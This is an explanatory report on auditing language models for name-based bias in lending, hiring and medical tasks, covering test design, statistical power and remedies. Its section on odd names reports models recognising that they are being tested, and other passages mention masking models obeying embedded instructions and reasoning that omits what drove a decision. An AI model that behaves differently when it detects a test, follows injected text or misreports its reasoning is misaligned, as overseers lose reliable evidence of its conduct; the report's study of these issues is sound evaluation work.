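A faulty comparison can make a model appear to fail. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on invented job applicants, borrowers and patients, each under six names. In an earlier draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the typical gap between two runs of the same file. They got about 2.4 and interpreted it as a substantial disparity.

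They later proved that this ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect, because the spread caused by noise grows with the number of names. For the thirteen names in the loan panel, it would be about 3. The tester should instead compare the spread across thirteen names with the spread across thirteen runs under one name.

The answer format can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine models compare pairs of résumés. When they had to choose one, they mostly picked whichever came first, and applicants from other ethnic groups appeared to win 0.39 times as often as Anglo applicants. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94 percent of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Ties can hide a slight preference, though, so they don't prove that the models were impartial.

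#### Why a failure does not establish group bias

A higher score for Taylor Swift than for Taylor Whitcomb can reveal an error that affects people who share a celebrity's name, and a different score for Qzxvk Wplrt can reveal one that affects applicants with unusual names. Neither result is evidence of how the model treats a social group such as women, and the nonsense name doesn't belong to any group.

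A model's reaction to a random string can also suggest a group effect worth testing. If the string lowers the score because it splits into several tokens, real names with several tokens might lower it too. Nayeem and Rafiei found that Black women's names were less likely than White men's to be single tokens. The tester would need many real names from each group to find out whether this affects scores.

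A result would reflect everything the names suggest, not only race. Morla and colleagues found that people and models identified the intended race of every name in their test, but the names also suggested social status. One model judged the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad in 70 percent of ratings, and another did so in 100 percent.

### Why a pass is weak evidence of fairness

A model may ignore an absurd name and still respond to cues in an ordinary one. It could treat Qzxvk Wplrt as a data-entry error, for example, but Lakisha Washington doesn't look like one. No published experiment appears to have tested both kinds of name on the same files, so the evidence is indirect.

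The best of it comes from comparing different cues for the same group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled race in four ways:

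- **Name:** a note told the model the user's first name, such as Tyrone.
- **Dialect:** the request used African American English, so "I have had" became "I done had".
- **Conversation:** the model first saw an earlier chat with a Black or White user.
- **Statement:** a note gave the user's race directly.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave reliably opposite results about which race the model favoured. A tester using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

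Tests that used names usually found little or no difference between Black and White users, while the results of tests that used dialect contradicted the majority result in six of the nine combinations. An audit that used only names could therefore have passed a model that gave different advice to people who wrote in different dialects.

One possible reason is that the models often didn't link the names to a race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 8.6 to 35.6 percent of prompts with Black names, depending on the list of names, and for 99.3 percent of prompts that stated the user was Black. The race a model guessed also predicted its advice better than the race the researchers meant to signal.

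Another possible explanation for the dialect results is that dialect changes the wording of the request, and a model may react to the wording without drawing any conclusion about race. OLMo2-7B never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. The different advice matters to the user whatever the cause. But if ordinary cues for the same group aren't interchangeable, a test that uses an absurd name, which signals no group, can't replace a test that uses any of those cues.

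#### What a model knows and what it does

It would be just as wrong to infer a failure from the associations a model has learned. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether such associations predict decisions, using ten Chilean surnames linked to the elite, ten common surnames and ten rare ones. Eight models first divided 100 points among levels of school and university prestige for each surname. They then scored invented applicants with the same qualifications but different surnames for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid.

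Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, by 7 to 62 points, but applicants' scores hardly differed between the two groups. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest status gap, yet its scores for applicants differed by only 0.01 points. All eight models gave higher scores to better-qualified applicants, so the small effects of surnames don't mean that the models were ignoring the files.

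Across the eight models, the correlation between the status gaps and the decision gaps was 0.20, which could easily be chance. With so few models, the true correlation could be strongly positive or negative, and most decision gaps were close to zero, which left little for the status gaps to predict. The experiment is better evidence that a strong association need not affect a decision than that associations never matter. For the loan test, asking a model whether it recognises Taylor Swift therefore can't replace testing the loan file under her name.

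In the same experiment, Qwen 3.7 Max passed the comparison between elite and common surnames, scoring them about equally, but that comparison alone does not show that the model scored named applicants lower. Applicants with elite surnames scored 2.7 points lower than the same applicants without any name. The drop was 3.3 points for common surnames and 5.8 for rare ones.

#### Effects that cancel out

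A name can also pass because it has two opposite effects that cancel out. Taylor Swift's fame might raise the loan score while suspicion of a fake application lowers it by the same amount. *PopResume* (2026) found that in 6 of 120 tests of résumé screeners, group membership affected scores through several routes, such as education, but the total effect was close to zero. In the loan file, the sentence confirming the applicant's identity helps separate the two effects. If Taylor Swift's score matches Mercer's without that sentence but is higher once the sentence removes the suspicion, the first result was not a real pass.

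#### Certifying a model

Researchers who run these tests warn against treating a pass as proof that a model is fair. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) made controlled changes to 572 CVs and concluded that the results "do not certify any model as fair for hiring". Morla and colleagues say that passing their test with ordinary names is necessary but not sufficient evidence of fairness.

A model can fail a test with absurd names and still treat real applicants fairly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that equal treatment in a name test doesn't establish that a hiring score measures what the employer needs.

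### Passes that come from insensitivity

Some tests are almost impossible to fail because the model's answers barely change. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, gave thin job applications nearly uniform ratings. Roy and colleagues measured this problem directly. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a résumé that met all the requirements, then removed the evidence for one, two or three required qualifications. Four models judged every version 20 times in several answer formats.

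The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the average judgement fell after the résumé lost three required qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |

When a résumé for a software engineering job lost three required qualifications, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. The model would therefore have passed a yes-or-no test even if a name had lowered the score by the same amount.

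Nemotron-3-Ultra probably would have passed such a test even though names affected its scores. Roy and colleagues also gave the résumés American first names linked to five ethnic groups and compared the scores. Only Nemotron's scores differed significantly between groups. For one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. Its yes-or-no decisions corresponded to a cut-off of about 56, so it would very likely have shortlisted the surgeon under either set of names.

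A positive control guards against this mistake only if it uses the same files and the same answer format as the name test. If the bank's prompt asks for "approve" or "deny", the tester has to show that a cut in income changes approvals, because a drop in a 0–100 score doesn't prove that the approval test works.

The control also has to suit the model. Morla and colleagues wrote borderline loan applications that a lender could reasonably approve or reject. Claude Haiku approved 93.8 percent of them and Llama 3.1 8B approved 56.0 percent. Llama therefore had much more room to change its decisions in either direction, so a pass by Llama is more informative.

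*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to models' economic choices. Before interpreting how a model trades efficiency against equality, it checks whether the model can pursue a single clear goal in the same setting and whether its choices are consistent. A name test needs the same two checks. The positive control serves as the first and the noise baseline as the second.

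### How large an effect a pass leaves open

Even a sensitive test can miss an effect if it has too few files. Suppose a tester runs 300 different loan files under two names and no decision changes. If the true flip rate were p, the chance of seeing no flips would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

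The 300 pairs have to be independent, so repeated runs of one file don't count as extra pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of applicants from 6,006 job postings. If a test of that size found no flips, the limit would be about 0.012 percent if every pair were independent, or 0.05 percent if each posting were counted once.

Some decisions will flip by chance. If decisions flip in 4.5 percent of 300 files under the probe name and in 4.5 percent under a harmless edit, the difference is zero, with a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the name could still be causing flips in around 3 percent of files.

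#### Statistical power

The chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size is its statistical power. Morla and colleagues calculated it for their own test by simulating a penalty for one of the six names. They measured the penalty as

d = change in score / standard deviation of repeated runs

If the loan score typically varies by 4 points between runs, a d of 0.5 is a penalty of 2 points.

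| Files | Runs per name | Power when d = 0.8 | Power when d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |

With twelve files and two runs per name, the test would detect a penalty of 0.5 only a third of the time. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 files with three runs each, which would raise that to 97 percent.

Their own results show the danger of stopping early. In four combinations of model and instructions, hiring scores did not differ significantly between groups with the first 12 applicants, but did after they doubled the number to 24. The gaps between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups were only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and White men's names scored lowest in all four.

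#### Showing that an effect is small

To claim that a name has no important effect, the tester needs an equivalence test. This means choosing the largest acceptable effect in advance and checking that the whole uncertainty range lies within it. Abdullah X set the limit at 0.10 standard deviations. Two of the models show why this matters:

| Model | Elite minus common surnames, in points | Uncertainty range | Within the limit |
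|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.05 | −0.38 to +0.53 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −1.27 | −6.90 to +4.44 | No |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so both models would have passed an ordinary test. But only Claude's result shows that the effect was small. GPT-5.4 Nano could have penalised elite surnames by almost 7 points or favoured them by more than 4.

One study can give a strong pass on one question and a weak pass on another. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that the patient's race and sex changed models' pain ratings by less than one point on a ten-point scale. But they describe their opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none", and their first experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids.

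The same applies to the ranking experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty as large as the 0.067 ranking positions found in the earlier charitable-aid study. They couldn't do so for lending or medical triage, because their test could have missed penalties of up to 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for medical triage.

### Whether an odd name reveals the test

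A name like Qzxvk Wplrt or Worthless Idiot might make the loan application look fake to the model. The model could then pass because it detects a test of whether names affect its decision and ignores the name, or fail because it lowers the score of a file that looks fake. Either result would be a poor guide to how the model treats real applicants.

Models sometimes recognise tests. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model more often mentioned being tested than its predecessors did. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers studying Claude Sonnet 4.5 found patterns of internal activity linked to test awareness and fakeness, including one for "fake or suspicious content". A nonsense name might activate such a pattern, but this research wasn't about names.

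The closest evidence comes from Vohra and Ravikiran, who used ordinary names. In a new session, they showed five models the ranking requests those models had received earlier and asked what each request had been for. When the four applications in a request were identical except for their names, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They did so just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they probably recognised the test from the identical text rather than from the names.

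When the applications also differed in quality, only 2 percent of the answers mentioned a fairness test. But when the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70 percent of these requests, and for 74 percent of similar requests with no racial contrast. The list apparently suggested the answer, so a tester should ask an open question.

Vohra and Ravikiran could not show that recognising the test changed the rankings, because a tie between identical applications is also the correct answer.

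A loan test sends one file at a time, so the model can't notice that the files are identical apart from the name. But an absurd name could make it suspect a test from a single file. Nobody appears to have published how often celebrity names, insults or random strings do this.

The tester can check whether a name makes a request look like a test by showing the model each request in a new session and asking what it was for. If the model mentions a test far more often for Qzxvk Wplrt than for Daniel Mercer, the nonsense name is probably the reason. This doesn't prove that the model identified the request as a test while scoring the file, since the question itself may prompt that answer.

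To find out whether scores change when a file looks fake, the tester could give a nonsense name to someone other than the applicant, such as the bank employee who checked the documents. The tester would then swap ordinary applicant names, such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, in files with and without the nonsense name. If the gap between Emily's and Lakisha's scores shrinks when the employee is called Qzxvk Wplrt, the model may be suppressing its usual reaction to names in files that look fake.

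## Reducing the effect of names

If a bank's language model makes different loan decisions depending on the applicant's name, the bank can change the prompt, the applicant's file, the way it reaches a decision or the model itself. The easiest remedies don't change the model, and they work well against some effects of names. But any remedy can also make the model less accurate or more likely to refuse, so the bank has to measure those side effects.

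### Adding a reminder to the prompt

Wang and Song added a short reminder to their prompts that the person might share a name with a public figure but was someone else, and that the labels should reflect only the text. Only one of their three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, had memory shortcuts, and the reminder removed all of them.

The reminder also made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender. When the text indicated a person's gender, for example with a pronoun, the model's accuracy fell from 85.9 to 77.7 percent. It wrongly answered "cannot determine" in 11.2 percent of these cases, up from 8.0 percent. A bank could accept this loss of accuracy because it has no use for a loan applicant's gender. Accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed at 99 percent or above.

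Wang and Song don't report whether the reminder also removed the increase in leadership ratings. Other evidence suggests that instructions work less well on scores than on factual labels. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues asked five models to score 60 Japanese-style résumés under twelve pairs of men's and women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the prompt told the models to disregard the name and gender completely, the gap was still 0.14 points, and the small drop could be due to chance.

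An instruction that works in a simple test can also fail in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four warnings against discrimination. When a simple hiring prompt included these warnings, four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and White candidates. The researchers then kept the warnings but added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. A bank should therefore test a reminder in the full prompt it uses for real applications.

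### Masking the name

Masking replaces the name with a placeholder. Wang and Song used "[PERSON]" for the name and "[OTHER PERSON]" for any celebrity the text mentioned. Masking also removed every memory shortcut. It raised accuracy on gender to 100 percent in all three models, probably because a name could no longer conflict with the pronouns.

Complete masking always passes a name-swap test, because the files of Taylor Swift and Daniel Mercer become identical. The tester instead needs to check that no trace of the name remains and that the model works normally with the placeholder.

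Masking names may stop a model from working normally. In a further test, Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter that replaced each name with "[PRIVATE_PERSON]". In four of the five models, this removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point gender gap. The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42 percent of the masked files. The researchers attribute the refusals to a clash with its safety filter, but they tried only one placeholder, so a plain word such as "Applicant" might have avoided them. A random string would be risky because it can also change a model's answers.

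#### Comparing masked and unmasked answers

Wang and Song also ran each text with and without masking, and kept the masked answer when the two differed. The final answer is therefore always the masked one, so the unmasked run is only useful for showing how often the name matters.

The two answers differed for 12.5 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna's labels and 1.6 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. When the text supported the label, false alarms were at most 1 percent. The comparison needs two queries per case, but a bank that already masks every file could run it on a small sample.

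Comparing scores would produce more false alarms. In tests by Hoffstedde and colleagues, masking made the résumés in each pair identical, but the models still scored 17 percent of the pairs differently at temperature 0. The bank should run the masked file twice to get a noise baseline, then compare the rate of disagreement with that baseline.

### What masking misses

Software that searches a text for names will miss some of them. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, estimate that their detector missed 10 to 13 percent of the names of people, places and organisations, and that it was more likely to miss rare names. Pham and colleagues warn that when a language model does the masking, it may follow an instruction in the text that was meant for a different model, instead of treating it as text to mask.

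A loan form makes masking easier because it has a field for the applicant's name. The bank can take the name from that field and search the rest of the file for it. It also has to look for nicknames, initials, email addresses and signatures. If there is a guarantor, the applicant and guarantor need separate placeholders, or the model may confuse their incomes.

A description can identify a famous person without a name. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, who was born in an island state. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) tests for such clues by having a second language model read a masked biography and name the three celebrities it most likely describes. One set of its masking instructions covers dates, places and organisations as well as names. A bank can't remove all of these from a loan file, because it needs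 the employment dates. But an ordinary applicant who shares a celebrity's name won't usually share the celebrity's life story, so the remaining clues matter more in tests that use real biographies.

Other details in a file can reveal a person's social group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities to résumés without names, then tested 18 models on them. The models that they asked to guess the applicant's ethnicity and gender were nearly always right. Languages were the main clue to ethnicity, and without them Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130. Across the models, résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did best, although every version had the same qualifications.

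Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, estimated how much of a gender gap in suggested salaries comes from the name. They asked models to suggest salaries for male and female versions of the same résumés. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The male versions received salaries 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher on average. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest. The researchers added the descriptions, so the shares could be very different in real résumés.

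Some tasks also need the name. A bank can't check an applicant against a sanctions list or a passport if the name is masked. It can do those checks first, then send the model a masked file for the repayment score.

### Averaging over several names

Instead of removing the name, the bank can score the file under several ordinary names and average the results. If there are k names in the panel, and f(x, n) is the model's score for file x under the name n, the final score is

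F(x) = [f(x, n₁) + f(x, n₂) + … + f(x, nₖ)] / k

The applicant's own name does not appear in this formula, so the expected score can't depend on it as long as every applicant gets the same panel. If the bank includes the applicant's name in the panel, the name still affects the score, but less. For example, if the name Worthless Idiot lowers a score by 8 points, it would lower the average by 1 point in a panel with seven ordinary names.

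In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of averaging on gender. Six small open models classified people as attorneys or paralegals from short biographies. Claude Opus wrote a male and a female version of every biography, and the researchers averaged each model's predictions for the two versions. They measured how often a model ranked a random attorney and a random paralegal in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5.

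Averaging helped more when the models relied heavily on gender. The researchers trained some versions on data in which gender almost always matched occupation, then tested them on biographies with the opposite pattern. Averaging raised their score from 0.27 to 0.91. For the original models, it raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.79. Masking all signs of gender worked about as well for the original models and takes less computation, because it needs only one prediction.

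Averaging is more useful when a model refuses masked files or handles them badly, since every copy contains a normal name. It requires k queries per applicant and changing the pronouns to match each name. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a fixed average ranks cases in the same order as the best model that ignores the irrelevant detail, but the probabilities can be too high or too low, so the bank may have to choose a new cut-off.

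*A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) proposes a compromise between masking and averaging, which is to replace the name in the prompt with a placeholder and define the placeholder with a list of similar names. This takes only one query, but because all the names appear in the same prompt, their effects may not average out.

### Letting a fixed rule decide

A language model can also extract the facts from a file and leave the decision to ordinary software. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) call this structured decomposition in *When Names Change Verdicts*. They tested it with their ICE-Guard cases, which change names, the source of an opinion or the framing of the facts.

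Their lending prompt asks the model to classify the applicant's credit as good, fair or poor, employment as stable or unstable, and debt relative to income as low, medium or high. The rule gives 2 points for good credit, 1 for stable employment and 1 for low debt. It approves anyone with at least 2 points.

The table applies this rule to the $15,000 loan application, whose applicant has held the same job for five years and never missed a payment. The model's classifications are invented.

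| Fact | As Daniel Mercer | Points | As Worthless Idiot | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Good | 2 | Fair | 0 |
| Employment | Stable | 1 | Stable | 1 |
| Debt relative to income | Low | 1 | Medium | 0 |
| **Decision** | Approve | 4 | Deny | 1 |

The rule never receives the name, but the name can still affect the decision through the classifications. "Good" and "fair" leave room for judgement. The file doesn't mention other debts, and the form has no "not stated" option, so the model has to guess. A safer form would have fields for the number of missed payments, the years in the job and the total debts, with "not stated" as an option, and software would do the classifying. Current models very rarely override a fact in the text, so a name would be unlikely to change these answers.

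The next table shows how often Basu and Chakraborty's edits changed the decision.

| Model | Model decides | Fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
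| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The flip rate fell for seven of the nine models. Basu and Chakraborty think GPT-5.2's rate rose because it extracted the facts inconsistently, but its rate started at only 11 flips in 300 cases, so part of the rise could be chance. The table combines all three kinds of edit, and names caused the fewest flips to begin with, and none in lending, so it doesn't show how much the method reduces the effect of names.

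The results also varied by field. With a fixed rule, no hiring decisions flipped, but in education, where flips had been rare, changing the source of an opinion now flipped 12.2 percent of decisions and changing the framing flipped 16.3 percent. The education form includes a question about the applicant's fit with the programme, which is hard to reduce to a fact.

Consistent decisions can still be bad. The lending rule approves an applicant with poor credit, a stable job and low debt, because the last two are worth 2 points. A bank would need a better rule, and by following one it would lose the model's ability to handle unusual cases.

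### Changing the model itself

As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Karvonen and Marks changed these numbers to remove information about race and gender. For race, they ran short cases about Black and White people through the model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

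v' = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. If v · u is 5 and the midpoint is 2, the formula moves the activation back by 3 along that direction and changes nothing else. Karvonen and Marks applied this to every token in every layer, and did the same for gender.

In the realistic hiring prompts, where gaps had reached 11 points, the edit usually reduced them to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. Masking names would not remove that clue. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

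This remedy requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a bank can't apply it to a model it uses only through a company's service. Karvonen and Marks also didn't test famous names. A tester could compute a "fame" direction from celebrities and matched controls, but that direction might not capture the model's information about a particular person. Taylor Swift and Charles Manson are both famous, but the facts that could affect their scores have little in common.

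Later work gives reasons for caution about internal edits, though it doesn't test the same method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) edited Llama-2-7B's activations to switch the gender they represented, then trained new classifiers to recover the original gender. The classifiers were right 78 percent of the time without an edit and 89 to 99 percent of the time after three kinds of edit. A stronger method reduced their accuracy to 63 percent, but accuracy at recovering the person's profession also fell, from 56.2 to 49.5 percent. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found that models can treat mortgage applicants equally across names and still hold information about race that can change their decisions.

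The most far-reaching remedy is to train a new model that never learns facts about named people. Cohen and colleagues replaced most names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184 and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models could recall almost no facts, but they answered questions about a supplied text better than matched models with ordinary training. The largest training run raised accuracy at spotting unsupported answers from 70.4 to 80.3 percent. These models are tiny by current standards, and few banks could afford to train a useful one this way. The researchers also didn't test the models on decisions about people.

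### Retesting with new names

A remedy can work for the names used to design it and fail for others. Basu and Chakraborty found five flips in 300 cases when Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the facts. They changed the prompt to address the cause and then found four flips. The difference could easily be chance, and they report no test on new cases.

To avoid this problem, the tester should set aside some of the loan files and a random half of the celebrities, insults and random strings, with their matched controls, before designing the remedy. The tester uses the rest to choose the wording, placeholder or rule, then settles every detail and tests the remedy once on the reserved names. Wang and Song held back 695 public figures in this way. Their reminder removed an 18.6-point effect on occupation labels in the first group and a 16.3-point effect in the second.

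Kang and colleagues took a similar precaution by fixing their set of questions about the renamed drama characters before running the models.

The tester should run the reserved names both with and without the remedy. In Wang and Song's experiment, even without a remedy, the effect of a famous name on GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership ratings was less than half as large in the second group as in the first. A tester who measured the first group before adding a reminder and the second group afterwards would have wrongly attributed the drop to the reminder.

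What to check depends on the remedy:

| Remedy | What to check on the reserved names and files |
|---|---|
| Reminder | Scores and decisions under each name |
| Masking | Traces of the name in the masked file, and refusals |
| Averaging | Whether a second panel of ordinary names gives nearly the same average |
| Fixed rule | The extracted facts as well as the decision |
| Internal edit | Scores under each name, and with other clues such as a college |

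The retest also needs a positive control, such as a cut in income, because a remedy that makes the model give every applicant the same score would pass any name test. If the bank's system also screens for sanctions, it must still flag names on the sanctions list.

Reading the model's explanations can't replace these checks. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of its written reasoning mentioned either.

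If the remedy fails and the tester revises it, the next test needs new reserved names, since the old ones have now influenced the design. The bank should also repeat the test when the model or the prompt changes, because a reminder that worked with one version may not work with the next.
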